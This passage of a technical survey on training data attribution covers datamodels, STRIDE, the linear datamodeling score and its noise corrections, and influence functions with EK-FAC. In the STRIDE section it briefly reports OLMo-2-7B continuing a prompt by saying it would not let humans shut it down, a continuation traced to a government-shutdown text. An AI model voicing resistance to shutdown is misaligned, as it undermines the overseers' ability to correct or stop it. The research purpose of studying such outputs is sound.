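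Heidari and colleagues tested both on an arithmetic task in which a small transformer has to apply three shifts in a row to a starting number. Removable data teaches two of the shifts, with three interchangeable groups for each. They trained a new transformer on each of 1,024 subsets of the 24 groups and predicted the readouts for other subsets. The squared error was 67% of the variance for the linear datamodel, 26% for the best method without the product structure (a kernel regression), and 7% for the matrix-chain version. When all three groups for one shift were missing, the typical error was 2.7 nats for the linear datamodel and 1.4 for the matrix-chain version.

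They designed that task to contain strong interactions, and the advantage was smaller elsewhere. In 96 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2-7B on documents that associate sports with music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on unseen subsets and a single sum-of-products model explained 67%. When Heidari and colleagues combined the results for different numbers of runs on a news-classification task, ordinary polynomial and kernel regressions estimated individual contributions better than the new models.

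Linearity can also change during training. In another arithmetic experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models on all 256 combinations of eight data groups and evaluated them every two epochs. Interactions between groups accounted for about 66% of the variance between combinations at one stage, but only about 22% by the end. Two halves of the hardest training problems reinforced each other around the time the models learned to solve such problems, but had become redundant by the end of training.

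No list of individual scores can preserve all this information, however accurate the scores are. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups, where a model succeeds only if its training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values of any two groups total 1/2. Yet four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. A readout that rises by 1/4 with each added group has the same Shapley values. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart, and in the first case would wrongly expect groups 1 and 2 together to do as well as groups 1 and 3.

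On an eight-group version of the shift task, the kernel regression's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the retrained readouts. Converting the same fitted regression into Shapley values and adding them up lost information, which reduced the correlation to 0.39.

### Lowering the cost

Datamodels require too much compute for language-model pretraining if every subset needs its own training run. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) replaces each run with a steering operator, a small learned adjustment to the output of one fixed model. The operator for subset $A_k$ uses the model's internal activations on an input to shift its scores for the next word. Training rewards better predictions on the examples in $A_k$ and penalizes changed predictions on other examples. A further term in the training objective pushes the effects of different operators to be additive.

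For a new query, STRIDE applies each operator and records how much the loss falls. It then looks for example scores whose sums over the subsets reproduce these measurements. The largest experiment had about 11.4 million training examples but only 1,000 subsets, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. STRIDE chooses one with few nonzero scores, using the same kind of penalty as a datamodel. This technique, called sparse recovery, can recover the scores exactly if few examples matter and the subsets overlap suitably. When $k$ of the $n$ examples matter, it requires a number of subsets proportional to $k \log(n/k)$, which for $k = 50$ is 617 times a constant. The theorem doesn't specify this constant, so 1,000 subsets may be enough but aren't guaranteed to be.

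More seriously, the introduction to *STRIDE* describes the operators as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the method section describes training them without any retrained checkpoints. As described there, an operator approximates the effect of extra training on $A_k$, starting from a model that has already seen the whole dataset. This is different from leaving $A_k$ out, so the scores need to be tested against real retraining.

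Dagli and colleagues ran such a test with 256 subsets of the pretraining data and 500 queries, at four model sizes from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE's rank correlation with retraining, or linear datamodeling score (LDS), was 0.158, 0.179, 0.160 and 0.167, from the smallest model to the largest. The strongest competitor, AirRep, which compares learned representations of the texts, scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models. It was too slow to complete on the largest, where STRIDE took 9.9 hours. In fine-tuning, STRIDE had the highest LDS on two of four datasets and AirRep on the other two.

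STRIDE is a little more accurate than its competitors and much faster, but a correlation of about 0.17 is weak. Seed noise in the retrained models may partly explain the low correlation, but individual attributions at this level of accuracy still need caution. Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model continued by saying it would not be shut down or silenced. STRIDE traced this response to a text advising federal contractors on what to do in a government shutdown. The text may have influenced the response, or the match may only reflect shared vocabulary.

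Another way to save compute is to retrain small models and apply the results to a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) tested this by training models of 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same training data distributions. The small models used 175 times less compute. Across the distributions, their losses correlated highly with those of the large models on test sets ranging from language benchmarks to pretraining text. The strength of the correlation depended on the test set and the size of the small model.

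This supports using small models to compare whole datasets, but agreement there doesn't imply agreement on the effect of a single example, which is a much finer difference than a change of training distribution. The approach also can't work for a behavior that the small model never shows, because the readout is then the same for every training set.

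## The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the readouts of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it has become the standard test of attribution methods. Datamodels use models trained on random subsets to estimate attribution scores, whereas LDS uses such models to check scores a method has already produced.

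### The procedure

Computing a method's LDS takes five steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train $R$ models on each subset, each with its own seed, and average their readouts for the query. Call this average $\bar f_R(S_k)$.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, which gives the additive prediction $g(S_k)$.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the $M$ averages and the $M$ predictions.
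5. Do the same for every query and average the correlations.

The Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank in its own list, then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. It is 1 if the two lists have the same order, −1 if one list reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data. They trained five models on each subset, 500 in all, and averaged the score over 2,000 queries. Other evaluations also use half the data but differ in the number of subsets or seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets, with five seeds each for language tasks and up to 100 seeds each for small regression problems. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets with three seeds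 each.

*Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, a documentation page for the quanda toolkit, says that LDS takes the most computation of the toolkit's benchmarks for attribution methods. The published version includes 100 models, each trained on a different subset of the data. The outputs of these models don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can save them once and test any number of methods against them.

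### A worked example

Suppose a training set has four examples, and a method gives them scores of 3, 1, −1 and 0. The half-size subsets are the six pairs:

| Pair | Sum of scores | Rank of sum | Measured readout | Rank of readout | Difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | −1 |
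| 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |

When no values are tied, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

The only mistake is the position of the pair 2 and 4, which has the lowest readout but the third-lowest sum. The sums give the right order in 13 of the 15 possible comparisons between two of the six pairs.

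Scores on real models are often below 0.5. If predictions and readouts are jointly normal, a method with an LDS of 0.4 orders two random subsets correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Seed noise lowers the score

The average $\bar f_R(S)$ is an estimate of the expected readout $\bar f(S)$, and with few seeds, noise in this estimate distorts the measured ranks. Park and colleagues got lower scores when they trained one model per subset instead of five. Bae and colleagues found that the scores of several methods rose as they added seeds, so they used as many as their compute budget allowed.

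Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out the size of this effect. They start with the Pearson correlation, for which the mathematics is simpler. Write the readout of one model as

$$f(S, s) = \bar f(S) + \varepsilon(S, s)$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero over seeds for every subset. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of $\bar f(S)$ between subsets, which is the signal that attribution tries to predict, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of the noise. Averaging $R$ independent seeds divides the noise variance by $R$, so

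$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f_R) = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

The noise does not change the covariance with the predictions, because it averages to zero whatever the subset is:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, \bar f_R) = \mathrm{Cov}(g, \bar f)$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Only the standard deviation of the readouts has grown, so

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, \bar f)}{\sigma_g \sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / R}} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

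Statisticians call this attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904. The "true" correlation here is the correlation with the expected readout, which would take infinitely many seeds to measure exactly.

To estimate $\lambda$, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 small image classifiers on halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. They also fine-tuned 8,000 copies each of two language models, with 20 seeds for each of 400 subsets. One was BERT on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the other was GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The median $\lambda$ over queries was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.39 for WikiText-2 and 0.19 for QNLI. At these medians, the measured correlation is the following share of the true one:

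| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | WikiText-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| 2 | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, even a method that predicted every expected readout perfectly would score only $1/\sqrt{1 + 3.43} \approx 0.48$ with one seed per subset and $1/\sqrt{1 + 3.43/5} \approx 0.77$ with five. Keeping 95% of the true correlation would take 32 seeds per subset on CIFAR-10, but only four on WikiText-2 and two on QNLI.

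The contrast probably arises partly because the image classifiers began from random weights, while both language models began from a fixed pretrained network. This fits the earlier finding by Nguyen and colleagues that initial weights caused more noise than batch order.

Training on more subsets doesn't reduce attenuation, because the formula doesn't contain $M$. The usual confidence intervals don't reveal it either, because they measure how much the score depends on which subsets the experimenter drew, and attenuation lowers the score for any draw.

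### Removing the effect of the noise

Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Vary and colleagues compute the variance between seeds within each subset, then average over subsets to get an estimate $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. They subtract the noise's share from the variance of the averaged readouts:

$$\hat\sigma_F^2 = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar f_R) - \frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

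Finally, they recompute the correlation with $\hat\sigma_F$ in place of the larger standard deviation. Suppose that two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 between subsets and that the noise variance for a single seed is 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, which leaves a signal variance of 1.0, so a measured correlation of 0.30 becomes $0.30 \times \sqrt{2.7} \approx 0.49$.

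The alternative is to average over more seeds, but for a fixed number of training runs, that means using fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove bounds on the error for a total of $N$ runs. With plain averaging and the best split between seeds and subsets, the bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, it shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

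The correction was tested against reference scores from seeds that the estimates had not used. As the number of subsets grew, the uncorrected estimates leveled off at the level the attenuation formula predicted, while the corrected ones kept approaching the reference. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds.

To convert the corrected Pearson correlation $r$ into a Spearman correlation, Vary and colleagues use a formula that holds for joint normal distributions:

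$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)$$

For a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. This conversion still worked well on WikiText-2, where the distribution was clearly not normal. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method, number of seeds and number of attribution models, the average Spearman correlation was always within 0.006 of the value a normal distribution implies.

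The correction is less reliable when a query's noise is much larger than its signal, because the result is then a small difference between two large numbers. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues kept the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the measured variance. This prevents extreme results but leaves some attenuation when $\lambda$ is more than three times the number of seeds. With two seeds, the threshold is $\lambda = 6$, which some CIFAR-10 queries probably exceed. The WikiText-2 evidence is a little weaker than the rest because those runs reused the same seeds for every subset, while the proofs assume that subsets are independent.

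Most published scores are not corrected for noise. To compare a new method with them, one can estimate the true correlation from two seeds, then divide it by $\sqrt{1 + \hat\lambda/5}$ to restore the noise of a five-seed evaluation. Vary and colleagues found that this matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed scores with 2 to 5 times fewer training runs.

### Using fewer subsets

A small number of subsets also biases the score toward zero. The ranks in step 4 are ranks among the $M$ sampled subsets, which are a coarse version of ranks among all possible subsets. If $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets, the average result from a sample of $M$ is

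$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \frac{(M-2)\rho + 3\tau}{M+1}$$

Here $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, not an attribution score. It is the share of pairs of subsets ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Under a normal distribution, $\tau$ is about two-thirds of $\rho$ when the correlation is weak. Substituting this into the formula gives about $\rho M/(M+1)$, so the measured correlation is on average about 80% of $\rho$ with four subsets, 97% with 32 and 99% with 100.

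Vary and colleagues remove this bias with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

In the worked example $\hat\tau$ is $(13-2)/15 \approx 0.73$. If the six pairs were random draws from a much larger collection of subsets, the correction would raise the score from 0.83 to 0.90. (They are in fact all the pairs there are, so the example needs no correction.)

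A bias of a few percent matters because averaging LDS over many queries cancels much of the random error but none of the bias. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score was as accurate with 32 subsets as the uncorrected score was with 96, and even with four subsets its typical error was 3.2%. Vary and colleagues averaged over all 40 seeds in this test and treated the score from their full set of 300 subsets as correct, so the correction reduced the number of subsets needed, not the number of seeds. At the usual 100 subsets, the bias is about 1%, much less than the 23% by which seed noise lowers a five-seed score on CIFAR-10.

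### Predicting the score of an ensemble

Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model the gradients come from and, for some methods, on random projections. Researchers often average the scores from several models (an ensemble), which usually raises the LDS but takes more compute.

The same reasoning predicts how much an ensemble will help. Let $c$ be the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the predictions $g(S)$, which one can estimate from the disagreement between two ensemble members. The correlation for $E$ members then follows from the correlation for $K$ members:

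$$\rho_E \approx \rho_K \sqrt{\frac{1 + c/K}{1 + c/E}}$$

If $c = 2$ and two members give a correlation of 0.30, ten members should give 0.39, and adding more members can't raise it above about 0.42. Vary and colleagues found that such forecasts, mostly made from two members, were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. One especially noisy version of TRAK needed five members on CIFAR-10.

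### What a high score leaves open

LDS doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Multiplying every score in the worked example by 1,000 would leave the ranks unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of two common methods had the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them alongside the real losses.

LDS doesn't test the sign of the scores either. All the subsets are the same size, so adding a constant to every score raises every sum equally. If the four scores were 5, 3, 1 and 2 instead of 3, 1, −1 and 0, the LDS would still be 0.83, but example 3 would seem to raise the readout instead of lowering it. A high LDS therefore supports claims about which of two equally large groups matters more, but not about how far or in which direction the readout will move when one of them is removed.

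The retrained models can supply some of the missing information. In a straight-line fit to the six pairs, one unit of score corresponds to about 0.15 of readout. Determining the constant requires models trained on subsets of a different size, such as the full training set.

A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring examples are the ones with the largest effects. Suppose one training example has an effect of 10 on the readout, and 10,000 others have effects of 0.2, half of them positive and half negative. The weak examples cause 80% of the variance between random halves, because $10{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = 400$ and $10^2 = 100$. A method that scored all the weak examples exactly but gave the strong one a score of zero would have a correlation of about 0.89, even though it missed the main cause of the behavior.

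Random subsets also usually contain similar amounts of any one kind of data. If 100 training examples teach the same thing, a random half will nearly always contain between 35 and 65 of them. LDS therefore provides little evidence about what happens when all 100 are missing. Testing that requires removing them deliberately.

Averaging the score over queries hides how much it varies between them. An average of 0.4 could mean 0.4 on every query, or 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Evaluations usually draw queries at random from a test set, but an investigator typically starts from one behavior, and the method may work much better or worse on that behavior than it does on average.

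Averaging over seeds hides changes in the spread of outcomes. If removing data changes the variance but barely changes the mean, as in the MNIST experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, predicting that change does not raise a method's LDS. They instead compare whole distributions of readouts. In one test, they trained small networks to predict concrete strength and used derivatives through the training run to predict the distribution of readouts after removing some data. The predicted distribution was closer than the original one to the distribution from retrained models, in both mean and overall shape.

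A low LDS can come from the readout rather than the attribution method. The score assumes that effects add, so interactions between examples limit how high the LDS can be for any set of attribution scores. In the password example, the best linear fit explains two-thirds of the variance when each example has an even chance of inclusion, so the highest possible correlation is $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. Seed noise lowers this limit further. At the CIFAR-10 median with five seeds, it would be $0.82 \times 0.77 \approx 0.63$.

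Interactions can make the LDS undefined, even when the Shapley values are exact. In the four-group example from Heidari and colleagues, the Shapley values predict the same readout for all six pairs of groups, although only four pairs succeed. Because the predictions are all tied, there is no ranking to correlate. A datamodel that included the interactions could rank the pairs perfectly. Heidari and colleagues therefore test such datamodels on their direct predictions and also measure the size of the errors.

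### Why scores from different evaluations are hard to compare

A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.24 on CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset and 0.39 with five. If two papers reported these scores for different methods, readers might conclude that the second method was much better. This problem mostly disappears within a single evaluation, because attenuation lowers every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor.

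The share of data removed matters for the same reason. If effects are additive, the variance of the expected readout across random subsets is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data kept. The product is 0.25 when each subset keeps half the data, but about 0.01 when it keeps 99%, so the signal variance is 25 times smaller. If the noise stays the same, the CIFAR-10 median of $\lambda$ rises from 3.43 to about 87. Five seeds would then preserve only 23% of the true correlation instead of 77%.

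If each subset left out just one of 50,000 images, the signal variance would be 12,500 times smaller than if it left out half. Even 100 seeds per subset would preserve only about 5% of the true correlation. Bae and colleagues saw a sharp drop of this kind for every method they tested when each subset lacked just one example. The methods usually kept the same order at the other fractions they tried. Park and colleagues likewise found that TRAK scored well on mostly the same queries with half the data as with three-quarters.

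Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing the seed, so they can measure the effect of removing as little as 1% of the data with one run per subset. But a method that perfectly predicts the average over seeds can still mispredict that particular run. On this test, MAGIC scored close to 1 when 1% of the data was removed and lower when 20% was removed. Because of these differences, an LDS of 0.9 for one particular run with 1% removed doesn't show that a method is better than one that scored 0.4 on five-seed averages with half removed. Both methods would have to be tested on the same retrained models.

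Smaller choices also affect the result. Some evaluations compute attribution scores from one model, while others use an ensemble of ten or more. *Daunce* (2025) thresholds the scores of every method it compares, which typically sets small scores to zero. The readout can also matter, since margins are usually closer to additive than losses or probabilities.

Scores can be reproducible when the settings match. Vary and colleagues evaluated an influence-function method on WikiText-2 with ten attribution models and five seeds per subset. They got a score of 0.464, compared with 0.468 in an earlier evaluation of the same setup.

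### The case for LDS over indirect tests

Despite these limits, LDS is better evidence than most tests that need less compute, because it compares predictions with the results of training models on different data. The usual alternatives measure whether scores are useful for something else, such as finding mislabeled examples. A method can do that well without predicting any retraining result. For instance, sorting the training set by loss would find many mislabeled examples, because they often have an unusually high loss.

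Bae and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to the effect of removing data, and that better counterfactual predictions may not improve performance on them. TracIn, one of the methods they compare, adds up the similarity between the gradients of a training example and the query at several checkpoints. Earlier work found it useful for detecting mislabeled data and choosing fine-tuning data, even though its connection to retraining is unclear.

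Tracing facts to their sources is another indirect test, and it can rank methods in the wrong order because the passages that state a fact may not be the ones that most affect the model's accuracy on it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on passages that a benchmark had labeled with the facts they state. Keyword search was better than TRAK at finding the labeled passages for a fact. But when they removed passages and retrained, removing the ones TRAK had chosen lowered the model's accuracy on the facts more than removing the labeled ones.

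## Influence functions and TRAK compared with retraining

A datamodel needs thousands of training runs because it is fitted to the results of training on different subsets of the data, whereas an influence function needs only one trained model. The influence function estimates how fast the readout would change if one training example were weighted slightly less, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing that example.

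### Deriving the score

Give every training example $z_j$ a weight $w_j$, normally 1, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted total loss $\sum_j w_j\, \ell(z_j;\theta)$. At a minimum the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell(z_j;\theta^*) = 0$$

Raising the weight of example $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ to this sum. To bring the sum back to zero, the parameters have to move by some amount $\Delta$. That movement changes the sum by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Setting $H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*) = 0$ gives

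$$\Delta = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

Let $m(\theta)$ be the readout of a model with parameters $\theta$. It changes by about $\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top \Delta$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function:

$$\tau_i = -\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$$

Removing the example takes its weight from 1 to 0, so $\tau_i$ is an estimate of the leave-one-out effect $f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\})$.

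The training gradient $\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ is the example's pull on the parameters, which is zero if the model already fits the example perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a parameter change. For the same pull, the change is small in directions where the loss is steeply curved, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large in flat directions. The query gradient $\nabla m(\theta^*)$ converts the parameter change into a change in the readout.

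### An example with one parameter

Suppose the training set is the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$ on each example $z$. The total loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 3$. The readout is the loss on a query value of 1, which equals $\frac12(3-1)^2 = 2$ at the trained $\theta$. The query gradient is $3 - 1 = 2$, and the Hessian of the total loss is 5 because each example contributes 1. The training gradient for example $z$ is $3 - z$, so its score is $-2(3-z)/5$.

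| Removed value | Influence estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −1.78 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.13 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.40 | 1.88 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly but are off by about 25% to 33% for every value except 3. One reason is that removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, which leaves a Hessian of 4. The other is that the estimate is linear but the readout is not. With 5,000 similar values instead of five, both errors would be far below 1%.

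### How deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation relies on three assumptions that are not safe for a deep network: the loss has a unique minimum, training reached it, and removing the data is a small change.

A network usually has many parameter settings with about the same low loss, so retraining can end at a different one from the original run. The Hessian $H$ may also have zero or negative eigenvalues, where the loss is flat or curves downward. A zero eigenvalue leaves $H$ without an inverse, and a negative one reverses the sign of the estimated movement in that direction. The usual fix is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but omits the curvature of the network itself, so for standard losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The damping term $\lambda I$, with $\lambda$ positive,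 adds curvature in every direction.

Training also typically stops before it reaches a minimum. The gradients then don't cancel, and the parameters have not had time to respond fully to each example. For example, along a direction with curvature 0.001, a constant pull of size 1 moves the parameters by about 30 over 300 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, but the inverse Hessian predicts a movement of 1,000. Damping can partly correct for this. With $\lambda = 1/(0.1 \times 300) \approx 0.033$, the prediction falls to about 29. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) likewise interprets a damped influence function as roughly the response to a limited number of further training steps.

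Removing half of 50,000 examples is not a small change, though removing one may be. The error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data.

### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They trained a logistic regression model, which has a convex loss, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The estimated effects of removing single examples closely matched the effects of actual leave-one-out retraining. They avoided computing the inverse Hessian itself by using LiSSA, which approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient through a series of fast steps on randomly chosen examples. This approximation was accurate even without using all 55,000 training images.

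They also reported success with a small convolutional network of 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this carried over to larger networks. For each network they picked the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence on it. They then removed these training images one at a time. Instead of starting again from scratch, they continued training from the finished model for 6% of the original number of steps. The rank correlations between estimated and measured effects were:

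| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay usually improved agreement with retraining. It penalizes large parameters, which adds curvature to the loss and makes it closer to convex. Agreement was generally worse in deeper networks, and it also depended on the test image. For LeNet on MNIST, using a test image with a median loss lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. On ImageNet, with two test images, all the correlations were below 0.15.

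Each correlation in the table comes from one test image and 40 training images. In a sample of that size, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so small differences between networks mean little. The decline from 0.87 to 0.22 on MNIST is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

The reference measurements had problems too. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Continued training alone could therefore hide the effect of removing one image among 1.2 million. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of images instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later examined the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions, to find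 the cause of the fragility.

In their 2022 reply, Bae and colleagues split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** Influence functions describe a change near the trained model, while retraining starts from the initial weights.
- **Proximity.** Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- **Non-convergence.** Retraining may include the effect of training for longer.
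- **Linearization.** The estimate follows a straight line.
- **Solver.** Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse.

Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps caused most of the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining in every neural network they tested, from small regression networks to a two-layer language model. They call these gaps rather than errors because each is a difference between two counterfactuals. In their view, influence functions estimate a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining, and do so reasonably accurately.

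Researchers disagree about the size of the warm-start gap. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and continued training gave similar parameters and similar correlations, but the starting point made a large difference in the networks Bae and colleagues tested.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that result from starting with the trained model $\theta^s$ and raising its loss on one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible. For the removal of example $i$, and with the total loss in place of their average, these parameters minimize

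$$\sum_j D_j(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes distance from the trained parameters. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output $y_j$ on training example $j$ has moved from its original output $y_j^s$:

$$D_j = \ell_j(y_j) - \ell_j(y_j^s) - \nabla \ell_j(y_j^s)^\top (y_j - y_j^s)$$

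For squared error, this is $\frac12(y_j - y_j^s)^2$. For the cross-entropy loss used in language models, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. In both cases the true label drops out, and the trained model's own predictions become the targets. Without the $-\ell(z_i;\theta)$ term, the best parameters would be exactly $\theta^s$, even if the original training had stopped early.

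Suppose training of the one-parameter model stopped at $\theta = 2.5$ instead of 3, and the removed value is 3. Continued training on the remaining values, 0, 1, 2 and 9, would raise $\theta$ to their mean, which is also 3. Continued training on all five values would do the same, so the removal does not cause the increase of 0.5. The PBRF without damping instead gives 2.375, which is slightly further from the removed value, because that example had been pulling $\theta$ upward.

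Near $\theta^s$, the divergence terms have curvature $G$, so to first order the PBRF moves the parameters by $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^s)$, which is the damped influence formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes replacing the Hessian as giving the exact influence for a different object.

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates with three references. On MNIST the rank correlations were:

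| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The high correlations with the PBRF show that the linearization and solver errors are fairly small, but not that influence functions predict retraining, because Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF so that the damped formula would be its first-order approximation. They propose it as an alternative gold standard because uses such as finding mislabeled examples don't require exact retraining effects. That is reasonable for those uses, but whether a model would have become misaligned without certain data is a question about retraining, and a method could match the PBRF perfectly and still answer it incorrectly.

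The near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from removing only 20 examples, one at a time, and each removal has a tiny effect. The same kind of scores correlate better with retraining when tests remove large groups of examples and average over seeds.

### EK-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids negative curvature but is still far too large to store. For GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, it would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC, which exploits the structure of the network's layers.

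EK-FAC first ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights for one token is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's curvature depends on how the products of $a$ and $\delta$ vary together. EK-FAC's predecessor, K-FAC, treats $a$ and $\delta$ as independent, so it requires only the averages of $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$. A GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two averages have 10 million in total.

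The eigenvectors of these two matrices define directions in the layer's weight space. EK-FAC keeps these directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient. This corrects some of the error from assuming independence. To apply the inverse, EK-FAC expresses the query gradient in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. The dot product of this vector with each training gradient gives that example's score.

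### TRAK

TRAK replaces the network with a simpler model for which influence functions are known to work. Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer as the readout and approximate it near the final parameters by a linear function:

$$\hat m(\theta) = m(\theta^*) + \nabla m(\theta^*)^\top (\theta - \theta^*)$$

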